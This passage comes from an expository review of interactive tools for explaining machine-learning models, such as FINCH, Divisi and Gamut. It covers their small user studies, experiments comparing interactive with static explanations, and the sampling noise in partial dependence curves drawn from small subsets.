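The grid would also include comparisons that someone using an interactive tool can skip. In another of Kleinau and colleagues' examples, a model predicts diabetes from a telephone health survey. They select people who exercise, then narrow the selection to those who also have high blood pressure, and conclude that high blood pressure neutralises the protective effect of exercise. Their curves can't establish this, because none of them shows people with high blood pressure who don't exercise.

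Suppose the predicted risk is 50% overall, 40% for people who exercise, and 65% for those who exercise and have high blood pressure. If the risk is 75% for people with high blood pressure who don't exercise, the model still predicts a lower risk for those who do, although the first three figures make the benefit of exercise seem to disappear. A FINCH user could find the fourth figure by changing the chosen instance, but they would have to think of doing so. A grid of all four combinations of exercise and blood pressure would show it from the start.

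Grids become impractical when nobody knows which features to use. With 11 features cut into three bands each, there are 120 ways to choose three conditions for one plotted feature, and each choice gives 27 subsets. That makes 3,240 curves for one plotted feature and 35,640 for all 11. The maker of a static grid has to choose a few of these in advance, along with the cut-offs. Inglis and colleagues reduce the problem for pairs by plotting only those with high interaction scores, but their plots cover at most two features at a time. An interactive tool lets the user postpone the choice, follow up a surprising result, and move a cut-off that looks arbitrary.

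An interactive view can also keep the page clear. *Supporting Greater Interactivity in the IPython Visualization Ecosystem* (Martindale et al., 2024) cites "details on demand" as an established principle for designing interactive tools. FINCH follows this principle by leaving the true outcomes and the spread of predictions out of the main plot until the user asks for them. A printed grid would have to show these for every subset or omit them.

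Fixed plots are better for comparing many subsets at once, including those where the effect doesn't differ. *Partial-dependence Profiles* also plots predicted apartment prices by construction year for ten city districts. The curves are roughly parallel, so the effect of construction year is about the same in every district. A FINCH user would see one district at a time and have to remember the others.

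Static plots are also better for reports, because every reader gets the same figure and a colleague can regenerate it from a script. DALEX by default draws its curves from 100 randomly chosen rows, so a second run can look slightly different unless the script uses all the rows or fixes the random seed. To repeat a FINCH result, the colleague would need the model, the data, the chosen instance, the added features and the smoothing setting. Someone who finds a striking subset interactively would do well to publish it as a static grid that includes the neighbouring subsets.

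## What happened when practitioners tried these tools?

The developers of FINCH, Divisi, PDPilot and SUBPLEX each asked practitioners to try their tool, or at least watch a demonstration, and recorded their reactions. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Gamut*, for a tool of the same name that shows curves for a whole model next to explanations of single predictions. All of these studies were small. We can learn a fair amount from them about how people who work with data use such tools, but far less about how much the tools help.

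| Tool | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| FINCH | 5 machine-learning experts | Answered questions about a diabetes model |
| Divisi | 13 data scientists | Spent about an hour looking for groups in airline data |
| Gamut | 12 data scientists | Spent an hour and a half answering questions about two models |
| SUBPLEX, first study | 5 data scientists | Explored a credit model during a one-hour interview |
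| SUBPLEX, second study | 8 data scientists at a bank | Watched a case study and commented, in about half an hour |
| PDPilot | 7 machine-learning practitioners | Analysed a model |

### FINCH and its usability score

Before building FINCH, Kleinau and colleagues asked three machine-learning experts what they would need to see to understand feature interactions. One of these experts was also among the five participants in the later user study, and so was partly judging a design they had helped shape. All five participants had a lot of experience with machine learning and knew SHAP, and four knew partial dependence plots.

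Each session began with a guided tour of the tool using the bike rental data. The participant next worked independently on a model of diabetes risk, answering questions and thinking aloud, and then filled in questionnaires.

All five participants quickly grasped the idea of a subset based on one feature, which one called "nice and intuitive". Some took longer to understand what happened when they added more features, and needed help. The band showing the spread of predictions was also confusing at first, and one participant thought it showed how unsure the model was about its prediction.

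The optional interaction-effect view, which separates a feature's uniform shift of the curve from the rest of its effect, was much harder. All five participants struggled with it, though three eventually felt they understood it. But the formula behind the view can show an interaction between correlated features when the model contains none, so even someone who reads it as intended could draw the wrong conclusion. Kleinau and colleagues suggest either significantly reworking the view or providing a longer tutorial, but a tutorial would not fix the formula.

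FINCH scored 82 on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten statements, such as that the system was easy to use, and the user rates each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. If $r_k$ is the rating for statement $k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{k \text{ odd}} (r_k - 1) + \sum_{k \text{ even}} (5 - r_k)\right]$$

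Scores run from 0 to 100, but they aren't percentages. Answering 3 to every statement gives a score of 50. Agreeing with every favourable statement and disagreeing with every unfavourable one, but never strongly, gives 75. Usability researchers commonly treat about 68 as average.

Kleinau and colleagues describe the average score of 82 as excellent. It is a good score, but there were only five participants, and if one had scored FINCH 20 points lower, the average would have been 78. More importantly, none of the ten statements is about whether the user understood the model, so someone who confidently misread every curve could still give FINCH 100.

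Another questionnaire, the explanation satisfaction scale, comes closer to measuring understanding, but it also relies on self-reports. The experts agreed that FINCH's explanations helped them understand the model and were satisfying, sufficiently detailed and useful for their goals. They were neutral on whether the explanations were complete and whether they showed how to use the model. They disagreed with each other on whether the explanations conveyed how accurate, reliable or trustworthy the model was.

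The split makes sense, because FINCH explains the model's behaviour around one instance, and the experts wanted wider measures such as R² before deciding whether to trust the whole model. Answers also varied on whether the tool helped to validate the displayed results, partly because some participants took the question to mean validating the model, while Kleinau and colleagues meant checking the curves. While working on the diabetes data, three of the five participants used the true outcomes and the spread of predictions to check what they saw.

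### What surprised the Divisi users

Nine of the 13 data scientists who tried Divisi had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a tool made for it. Five wrote their own filters with general-purpose programming libraries. One of the five said this meant exploring only the features they were already interested in.

Sivaraman and colleagues gave participants a survey of 129,880 airline passengers with 22 features, including age, flight distance, length of delay and ratings of services such as Wi-Fi. In the first task, participants looked for types of passengers who tended to be dissatisfied with their flight. Overall, 57% of passengers were dissatisfied. In the second, participants looked for groups on which a model that predicted satisfaction had an error rate above its 4.8% average. In both tasks, they had to choose findings to present to the airline.

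Four participants expected delays to be a common feature of the dissatisfied groups, and one expected baggage handling. Neither came up often, but poor or neutral ratings for Wi-Fi, online boarding and gate location did. One participant who had expected delays to be the main complaint wrote a rule for long departure delays and confirmed that those passengers were less often dissatisfied than the groups Divisi had listed. This was a sensible check because the search can miss groups.

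The result may be less surprising than it looks, because passengers rated the Wi-Fi and the whole experience in the same survey. Someone in a bad mood could have marked everything down, but their mood would not have changed the length of a delay. A poor Wi-Fi rating could therefore identify unhappy passengers very well even if the Wi-Fi had little to do with their unhappiness.

In the second task, eight participants noticed that the model was often wrong about passengers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and seven noticed the same about passengers who had given several neutral ratings. Three concluded that mixed ratings, high for some services and low for others, could lead to more errors.

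Six participants reasoned about feature interactions by editing the rules. One switched a rule between economy and business class and concluded that in-flight service mattered less to economy passengers. That conclusion requires four dissatisfaction rates (for good and poor service in each class), but switching the class in a single rule gives only two.

Five participants wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or spurious correlations. Divisi reduces this risk by searching one part of the data and calculating the figures it displays from another, but it doesn't offer a test that users can run. More than five participants may have had such doubts, because Sivaraman and colleagues counted only those mentioned in recordings and transcripts of the sessions.

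The participants also disagreed about what makes a subgroup worth reporting. Eleven ranked groups by their rate of dissatisfaction or error, and seven also looked for groups that contained a large share of the cases. Six adjusted the preference for simple rules, partly because simple rules would be easier to explain to the airline.

Nine people, mostly those with more experience of subgroup analysis, used the map that shows which passengers each rule covers. One used it to narrow the top five rules to three that covered the same population. Another said that without the map they would have thought their groups were representative, but it showed that their groups still missed many errors. But six participants found the map difficult at first, and five said the same of the ranking controls.

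### Gamut and the appeal of a ready explanation

Gamut works with generalised additive models, which have a separate curve for each feature and make a prediction by adding up the heights of the curves. The models in the study had no feature interactions, so each feature's curve had the same shape for every subset. The study therefore couldn't test whether people can find interactions, but it does show how they combine a view of the whole model with explanations of single predictions.

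Hohman and colleagues invited 200 randomly chosen data scientists at Microsoft, received 33 replies and selected 12 people, half of whom had only one year of experience with machine learning. Inviting people at random is a better way to recruit than asking acquaintances, although those who reply are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't.

Each participant chose one model that predicted a number, such as a house price, and one that predicted a category, such as whether a patient had heart disease. For each model in turn, they spent five minutes writing down their hypotheses about it, then used Gamut to work through about ten prepared questions.

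Every participant successfully answered both the prepared questions and their own. This shows that people can learn to use Gamut quickly, but because everyone succeeded, it doesn't show how much the tool helped. Participants might have done just as well with printed curves, which were then the usual way of studying these models. When Hohman and colleagues asked about interactivity, participants couldn't think of a way to answer the questions without it, but they hadn't tried the printed curves.

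All 12 participants used both the curves for the whole model and the explanations of single predictions, often moving between them. Beginners tended to prefer the explanations, more experienced participants used the curves more, and the most expert combined the two easily. One participant noticed that many small contributions together made up a substantial part of a single prediction, which they would have missed if they had followed the common practice of looking only at the few most important features. Some participants at first mistook the explanation of a single prediction for a description of the whole model.

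Most worryingly, participants were eager to explain what a chart showed without first asking whether it was correct. They also used the model to confirm what they already believed about the data. Gamut's curves at least describe the model exactly, because the model consists of those curves. Accepting a chart without checking it would be riskier with FINCH's interaction-effect view, which can misrepresent the model.

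Participants rated Gamut highly, with average scores for its usability and its views all between 6.0 and 6.67 on a seven-point scale. All 12 wanted to use it on their own data, and several later got in touch about using it with their teams. These follow-ups are stronger evidence of interest than ratings given in front of the researchers.

### SUBPLEX and PDPilot

The five data scientists in the first SUBPLEX study were more sceptical. They had three months to five years of experience building models, and explored a model of credit applications. In one or two groups, they found surprisingly large weights on features whose values the developers had scrambled. They suspected that the model was overfitted, that information had leaked into the training data, or that the explanation method was at fault.

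Chan and colleagues think that showing explanations for several groups at once encourages this kind of questioning. That may be true, but a large weight on a scrambled feature is also an obvious warning sign, because such a feature should be useless, and Gamut's participants had no such clue. Most of the SUBPLEX participants also distrusted the map of dots, because they knew something about how such maps are made. They still found it hard to remember and compare many features without it. The map also drew their attention to unusual cases, and they often selected outlying dots to find out how they differed.

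For a later version of the SUBPLEX paper, Yuan, Chan and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight data scientists at a commercial bank, one of whom had been involved throughout the design process. The researchers gave a tutorial and then presented a case study about loan applications, while the participants asked questions and commented. All eight liked the interactivity compared with their existing tools, which were mostly static plots or separate web applications. Seven preferred having the tool inside their coding notebook. These opinions are about a demonstration, so they carry less weight than the experience of people who had to solve a problem with the tool.

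The bank's data scientists wanted to look at very different subsets. One was interested in applicants on the border between clusters. Another wanted to look at features related to age, to make sure the model was not biased, and a third at groups defined by race, gender and other sensitive characteristics. A fourth wanted to examine features whose effect on the outcome changes direction. Subsets chosen in advance would have suited few of them.

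*PDPilot* studied how seven practitioners used the tool's ranking, filtering and clustering to analyse a model. Two of its three authors had also worked on SUBPLEX.

### What users of different tools had in common

All five FINCH participants frequently adjusted feature values to see how the predictions changed, and most of the Gamut participants did the same. Divisi users edited the conditions in rules. These actions seem similar but make different comparisons. Changing a house's quality rating in Gamut keeps everything else about the house the same, whereas changing the value of an added feature in FINCH produces a curve from a different group of real instances, which may differ in other ways too. Someone used to a tool like Gamut could easily mistake a difference between two groups for the effect of the feature they changed.

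Users also want to know exactly who or what is in the current subset. One FINCH participant asked for a logical description of it, and another pointed out that loose matching could be a problem for people interested in specific values. Kleinau and colleagues concluded that a clear specification was crucial. The label would have to show both the chosen values and how many of the instances match them. In the first SUBPLEX study, participants questioned how the tool had formed its groups. One of the bank's data scientists wanted those details in the output so that other teams could reproduce the results.

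People who started with one level of explanation often asked for another. A FINCH participant wanted explanations of the whole model. Gamut already explained both the whole model and single predictions, and its users asked to compare groups of instances, either groups they defined themselves or sets of similar cases. One of the bank's data scientists said that global explanations were too general and individual ones too detailed, and that SUBPLEX helped by providing a level in between.

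In several of the studies, participants also needed help from the researchers before they could use the more complicated views. Someone who installs one of these tools alone has only the documentation, and may give up on a view that the participants came to like, or misunderstand a view and keep using it.

### What these studies cannot show

The studies of FINCH, Divisi, Gamut and SUBPLEX had no comparison group. Sivaraman and colleagues explain that data scientists have no commonly used alternative to Divisi. But five of their participants already wrote filters by hand, and a second group could have done the same tasks that way. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the data with an interested researcher present. Participants might also have been surprised by the delays if they had used their own filters.

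There is also very little evidence of objective understanding, meaning how well people answer checkable questions about the model. FINCH's participants answered questions about the diabetes model, but Kleinau and colleagues report no scores. Gamut's participants all succeeded, and Divisi's tasks were open-ended. The scrambled features in SUBPLEX could have tested whether people notice a fault, but Chan and colleagues don't say how many of the five did.

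With the diabetes data, Kleinau and colleagues themselves drew a conclusion about exercise and blood pressure from curves that couldn't establish it. If a user made the same kind of mistake, a usability score wouldn't reveal it, but a question about the predicted risk for people with high blood pressure who don't exercise might.

Studies with five to 13 participants find many of the common difficulties but miss many of the rare ones. If a difficulty affects one user in five, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen participants will have it, and a 95% chance with 13 participants. For a difficulty that affects one user in 20, the chances are only 23% and 49%.

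Studies this small are poor at measuring how common a problem is. Three of the five FINCH participants felt they understood the interaction-effect view in the end. Even if they had been a random sample of experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would feel the same runs from about 15% to 95%. All five struggled, which is more informative because the corresponding interval starts at about 48%.

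The participants worked with data the researchers had chosen, and the sessions whose length is known lasted at most an hour and a half. People know their own data better, which could help them notice an implausible curve but could also make them quicker to accept one that fits what they already believe, as the Gamut participants tended to do.

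## Does interaction improve understanding compared with a static display?

The studies of FINCH and Divisi can't be used to answer this question because no participants used a static display for comparison. Several experiments on other explanation tools did include one, but their results conflict. In most of these experiments, the interactive version also showed people more information, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of interaction.

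Measuring the effect of interaction requires comparing the tool with a static display that shows the same information. Suppose one group studies the bike rental model using a single average curve for the hour of the day, and answers 50% of the test questions correctly. A second group uses a tool that redraws the curve for any subset, and gets 75% right. The second group had interaction, but it also saw separate curves for workdays and days off, which the first group never saw. If a third group saw the same subset curves on paper and got 72% right, the extra curves would account for 22 of the 25 points and interaction for the other three.

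### Experiments with unequal information

The best evidence that interaction improves understanding comes from an online experiment about university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, to work out how a model rated applicants to a master's programme. The model gave each attribute of an applicant, such as a test score, a fixed weight, then added up the results and placed the applicant in one of four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

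People using the interactive versions could change an applicant's details and see the new decision, while those using the static versions could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. Some versions also had a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions with checkable answers, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three of the questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't answer by assuming, for example, that better grades help.

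| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only (control) | 4.6 | – |
| Static, decisions only | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Static, with bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Interactive, decisions only | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Interactive, with bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using interactive versions answered about two more questions correctly and took 4.75 minutes longer. Those figures seem to count the control group as static. If we compare each interactive version with its static counterpart, the gain is still a substantial 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers, for a little over four extra minutes. Interactive users also rated their understanding somewhat higher, but they trusted the algorithm no more than other participants did.

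In the versions without a bar chart, static users saw 20 applicants, while interactive users could get more information by creating as many as they liked. The bar chart should have narrowed this gap, because users can work out roughly how much each attribute counts from a few charts if the model's weights are fixed. Interaction still raised scores by 1.5 answers in the versions with the chart, so extra information probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

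But the test may not have measured understanding. Cheng and colleagues describe participants as "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that the interface stayed open during the test. Participants with the interactive interface could then have entered the applicant from a question and read off the decision without learning how the model worked. Looking up answers is useful, but a test of understanding would need participants to answer without the interface.

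*Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) found no gain in understanding from interaction. Its 80 participants, who knew little about AI or insurance, advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. Every version of the interface had a card for each feature showing how much, according to SHAP, it raised or lowered her price. Half the participants could also sort the cards and open a page showing what she would pay if a feature had another value, such as a different model of car. In a separate comparison, half of the 80 participants saw added text about how the model worked and why insurers use each feature.

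Participants who could explore got an average of 14.7 out of 22 questions right, compared with 15.1 for those who couldn't. From the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to +0.8 questions, so exploring probably added less than one correct answer, if it added any. Exploring made people more satisfied, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 6 instead of 4.1, but the added text raised satisfaction by more. Participants who had the added text also got about one more question right, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

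Bove and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Cheng and colleagues' because people see insurance as a secretive industry and may welcome any openness. That could explain the satisfaction but not the test scores, which are more likely due to the questions. Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen if an attribute changed, which users of the interactive display could try for themselves. In their sample questions, Bove and colleagues asked whether a feature affects this customer's price, whether its effect is positive, and whether it would affect another person differently. The basic cards already answered the first two.

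*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) describes a much larger experiment on whether interaction helps people make better decisions. It set three tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. In two of them, people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime or break the terms of their release before trial. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The static version showed the model's prediction and coloured the features or words that mattered to it. The interactive version also showed the numerical weights and let people edit the defendant's details or delete words from the biography.

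People were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones in any of the tasks, even though the interactive ones gave more information. Participants took about 12 minutes in the versions with interaction and seven in those without. They were more likely to call the model's help useful when the explanations were interactive, at least in the two tasks about defendants.

This is weak evidence about understanding, because a person can know exactly why a model made a prediction without knowing whether it is right. One of the models was right 68.4% of the time on defendants like those in its training data, while unaided people were right 60.9% of the time, so people would often have done best to agree with the model.

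Liu and colleagues also asked people which three features had most influenced their predictions about defendants. In one dataset, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name previous convictions, although previous convictions were a better guide to the outcome. In the other dataset, they were more likely to name race and sex. Liu and colleagues reasonably warn that interaction might reinforce existing biases, but race was among the three features most closely related to the outcome in the second dataset, so naming it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

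Before the main experiment, 15 people used the tool under observation. Some hardly touched the controls and others played with them excessively. One person said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Subset tools could easily have the same problem, since a user can know how to add a feature without knowing which one is worth adding.

### Giving everyone the same information

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of control from the effect of information. They say they know of no earlier study that compared different kinds of interactivity while keeping the information equal.

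Kölmel and colleagues' participants studied counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is a copy of an instance with the smallest changes that would give it a different prediction. For a rejected loan applicant, the counterfactual might be the same applicant with a slightly higher income. The What-If Tool uses a real person from the data as the counterfactual, while Kölmel and colleagues' program generated artificial ones.

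The 64 participants were students of technical subjects, about half of them in computer science. They were non-experts only in that few knew much about explanation methods. The data had five features, labelled A to E, and an outcome F, with no real-world context, so nobody could rely on what they already knew about loans or exams. Only A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other.

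Participants could choose among ten data points and ask for ten counterfactuals at a time, as often as they liked. The program looked for examples that changed the prediction and had the smallest distance from the original:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\left|x_i - x_i^{\text{original}}\right|}{\text{range}_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the new value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Feature A ranges from 0 to 100 and feature B from 0 to 20, so with both weights at 1, a change of 10 adds 0.1 to the distance for A and 0.5 for B. If a feature's weight is lowered, changing it adds less to the distance, so it will change in more of the counterfactuals.

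The three groups differed in who set the weights:

- For the fixed group, every weight stayed at 1.
- For the second group, the system picked new weights at random for each request and had a 15% chance of excluding each feature, which meant that the feature could not change.
- The third group set the weights with sliders and could exclude features themselves.

After 30 minutes, everyone said which features affected the outcome, predicted the outcome for new data points, and picked the change most likely to reverse a prediction.

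| Average result | Fixed | Varied by the system | Controlled by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per data point | 65 | 114 | 52 |

The differences in objective understanding and satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the second group to understand the model best, but it didn't. With about 21 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of user control compared with fixed weights runs from about −1.2 to +0.6 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

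Kölmel and colleagues describe the test scores as high and think the task may have been too simple for control to help. The task was simpler than most real models, but random guessing would have earned about 4.5 points, so participants who scored between seven and eight still had a fair amount to learn.

Participants with user control selected data points and requested counterfactuals about twice as often in total as the fixed group, and they spent less time on each data point. They also excluded features about a third of the time, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable.

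The information wasn't perfectly equal, because the sliders allowed one test that the fixed group could not run. A participant could exclude A, B and C, ask for counterfactuals, and probably get an error message, which would suggest that D and E could not change the outcome by themselves. The slider group did no better despite this advantage, which makes the result more convincing.

The self-ratings are harder to interpret. The fixed group felt they understood the algorithm significantly better than the user-controlled group did, although the two groups' test scores were nearly the same. Kölmel and colleagues point to people's known tendency to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, which may be stronger when they see less of them. The sliders may also have made people aware of questions they couldn't answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, self-reported understanding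 rose with interaction, so self-ratings don't err in a consistent direction.

Subset tools might be less tiring than these sliders, because restricting a curve to winter has an obvious meaning and changing a weight in a search procedure does not. The paper also gives contradictory descriptions of which slider direction made a feature more likely to change. If the participants' instructions had the same contradiction, that could explain some of the frustration. The result on understanding is more relevant to subset tools, because it shows that people can explore twice as much without learning more.

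### Searching a large collection

Kölmel and colleagues' participants had only ten data points, so they could look at all of them. Interaction may be more useful when there is too much to read. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) tested this in *ExCritique* with a tool for checking the explanations AI models write when they answer questions about images. Other programs had already scored each explanation on whether its claims matched the image, whether it supported the chosen answer over the alternatives, and whether it mentioned the relevant parts of the image. Users had to find faults in both the explanations and the scores, since either could be wrong.

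ExCritique shows the distribution of each score next to a map that places similar examples close together. The user filters the map by selecting a range of scores, and can add further conditions. In Hossain and colleagues' demonstration, the user keeps only the model's wrong answers and then selects a range for each of the three scores, which leaves 11 examples. In one of them, the model wrongly said that two solutions had the same concentration of particles, yet its explanation had a perfect score for supporting the chosen answer. Much as in FINCH, the user refines the subset one feature at a time, but the result is a short list of examples to read instead of a curve.

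The comparison display resembled a spreadsheet, with the same images, explanations, scores and supporting details, plus the overall distribution of each score. Users could sort the columns and open any example, but they couldn't filter or use linked views. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners, 12 of them PhD students, used both displays for ten minutes each, with a different dataset in each. Hossain and colleagues varied the order of the displays and which dataset each one showed.

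Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with possible problems using ExCritique, compared with 1.69 using the spreadsheet-style display (p = .04). The 95% interval for the difference is 0.04 to 1.47, so the true benefit could be almost zero or nearly double the observed 0.75. Participants opened about six examples with either display, so the gain came mainly from choosing examples that looked more suspicious or from judging them more harshly. Nobody independently checked whether the flagged problems were real, so harsher judgment alone could explain the result.

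Participants' comments suggest that filtering helped them find examples. One wanted examples that scored high on one measure and low on another, and said "I can just do it with two clicks", while the other display required tedious scrolling. Another liked finding examples in the middle of a distribution, which are hard to reach by sorting. The task also suited the tool, because Hossain and colleagues encouraged participants to look for disagreements between the scores, and ExCritique had ready-made filters for several of these.

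The comparison display also lacked the filters that ordinary spreadsheet programs have. Several of the data scientists in the Divisi study already wrote filters in code. ExCritique's advantage over what practitioners use may therefore be smaller than its advantage in this experiment.

Participants felt they understood both the explanations and the scores better with ExCritique. These were two of five ratings, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. The experiment did not test understanding objectively. ExCritique scored 69.7 for usability and the spreadsheet-style display 72.5, while workload ratings were nearly identical. Some people also found the map cluttered, so the extra findings, if real, did not depend on ExCritique being easier to use.

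### What users could change

A user can interact with an explanation by hiding parts of it, altering the instance it explains, or choosing a different group of instances. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) compared the first two in *Interactivity x Explainability*. They showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identified birds in photographs. Some versions had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. Others showed the names or locations of parts of the bird when people pointed at the explanation. A third kind let people edit the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

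People's ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between any of the interactive versions and the static one. People liked the labels that appeared on pointing more than the static version. Half the participants said the slider made explanations less overwhelming, but half found editing overwhelming. Editing offered two options for each of six parts of the bird, which made 64 possible birds, and it was hard to tell which edit had caused which change.

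In 61 of the 72 editing trials, people changed one part at a time and changed it back before trying another. Six people also used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the static explanation. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend preventing users from making several edits at once. FINCH adds only one feature at a time and displays the previous curve next to the new one, which should also help users see the effect of each change.

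These results can't show whether interaction improves understanding, because people had roughly two minutes for each explanation and their ratings were self-reports. Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that the versions weren't directly comparable. For example, the slider version of one explanation lacked the colour scale of the static one.

The remaining study showed people something closer to what subset tools display. In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) combined explanations of single predictions into summaries for whole subsets, such as the instances the model got right and those it got wrong. They report that the summaries significantly affected people's ability to detect biases in data. This supports Britton's argument for subset-level explanations, though Krause et al. describe their paper as work in progress. The result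 supports showing people subset summaries, but a static page can also do that.

### Why the results differ

Interaction seems to have helped most when it let people produce what the researchers measured. Cheng and colleagues asked about changed applicants, and people using the interactive version could make such changes themselves. Hossain and colleagues counted suspicious examples, which people could find with filters. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, all three groups could get counterfactuals that answered the test questions, and interactive control made no detectable difference. This explanation is only plausible, because the pattern comes from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways.

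The interactive groups in Cheng and colleagues' experiment may also have done better because they spent more time. Participants could take as long as they liked, and static users might have caught up with another four minutes. Extra time isn't enough by itself, though, because Liu and colleagues' interactive participants took about five minutes longer and were no more accurate. Kölmel and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone the same amount of time.

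The studies are hard to compare because their participants ranged from online workers to AI researchers. But the benefit that Cheng and colleagues found did not depend noticeably on education or technical knowledge, so expertise may matter less than it seems.

The type of model matters more for subset tools. Cheng and colleagues' model added up weighted attributes, so raising a test score by ten points added the same amount for every applicant. Someone who tried this on one applicant learned a rule that held for all of them. If the model had included feature interactions, that rule could have been false for the next applicant. The strongest result in favour of interactive displays therefore comes from a model with no feature interactions for a subset tool to find, and we can't assume that people would do equally well when the effect of one feature depends on another.

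### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether people who refine subsets answer checkable questions more accurately than people who read static PDPs. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) describes a study with 30 people that included PDPs, but it examined whether a sequence of different explanations helped them judge a model's predictions for individual patients.

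The missing experiment would need at least three groups. One would get ordinary partial dependence plots, one a printed set of subset curves, and one a tool that draws the same curves on request. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of the extra curves, and comparing the last two would measure the value of interaction. Every group would need to be given the same amount of time. The researchers could test people with the display and again without it, to separate looking up an answer from remembering how the model works.

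The questions would have to depend on feature interactions. With the invented rentals from the first section, one could ask whether the model predicts more rentals at 8 am or at 2 pm on a day off. The correct answer is 2 pm, with 500 rentals compared with 100 at 8 am, but someone relying on the average curve would choose 8 am because the curve is slightly higher there. Other questions could check whether people draw false conclusions from the subsets they choose.

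Giving both groups the same information limits the experiment to a few curves, because printing many is impractical. An experiment with eight curves could find no benefit from interaction even if the tool would help greatly with thousands. Researchers would therefore also need a harder task, in which both groups can reach every curve but nobody has time to look at them all. ExCritique's experiment had roughly this form. A study of a subset tool could use the same design with problems planted in the model, so that researchers could check each problem participants reported.

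Such an experiment would also need more participants than most of these had. If scores varied as much as they did in Cheng and colleagues' test, each group would need about 60 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one question in 12.

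## Are the patterns users find in subsets real?

A user who refines a subset until its curve looks surprising may have learned something about the model, or may have made one of three errors, each of which needs a different remedy. The subset may have so few rows that its curve is mostly noise. Even with plenty of rows, someone who looks at hundreds of subsets will find a few that look odd by chance. And people can draw conclusions that an accurate display doesn't support.

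### Curves from a few dozen rows

FINCH aims for at least 50 rows in a subset. Suppose a model predicts the chance that a bike station will run out of bikes, and a user plots that prediction against the hour of the day for 50 rows. Each of the 24 hours then has about two rows. If the predictions range fairly evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is about 0.3. Dividing this by the square root of the number of rows gives the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the one that unlimited similar rows would give:

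$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.21 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.04$$

The standard error for each hour is on the left, and the standard error for the whole subset is on the right. Within two standard errors, the user knows the subset's overall average to about 0.08, but the average for any one hour only to about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the hour made no difference to the predictions, the highest and lowest of the 24 points would typically be about 0.7 apart.

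Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at every hour would take 36 rows per hour, or 864 in all. A user with fewer rows can group the hours. Four six-hour blocks would have about 12 rows each and a standard error of about 0.09.

None of this matters if the user only wants to describe those 50 rows, because the tool has the model's exact prediction for each one. The error arises when the user assumes that other rows of the same kind would give the same curve.

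A PDP for the same subset would be much steadier, since it uses all 50 rows at every hour. If the spread were similar, the standard error at each hour would be about 0.04. Every point also uses the same rows, so an unusual set tends to move the whole curve up or down instead of creating false peaks. Noisier curves are therefore another drawback of using only real rows, as FINCH does.

Smoothing a curve hides noise without adding information. FINCH leaves the curve for the hour unsmoothed, so the user can at least see the noise in its jagged shape. A smoothed temperature curve from the same 50 rows would look more trustworthy than it is. Averaging neighbouring points removes the sharpest jumps, but it can also spread one unusually high value into a broad hump that looks like a real effect.

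The optional band around FINCH's curve doesn't show the sampling error either. Kleinau and colleagues describe it as the uncertainty of the mean prediction at each point, but it shows the standard deviation of the predictions. In our example, the band would be about as wide with 2,000 rows as with two, although the standard error would fall from 0.21 to less than 0.01. With only two rows, the band is also a poor guide to the spread. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, two random rows will give less than half the true standard deviation about 38% of the time, so a narrow band may mean only that the two rows happened to be similar. Users could calculate the standard error by dividing the band's half-width by the square root of the number of rows at that point, but FINCH shows how the rows are distributed along the curve only as the brightness of a heatmap.

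### Looking at many subsets

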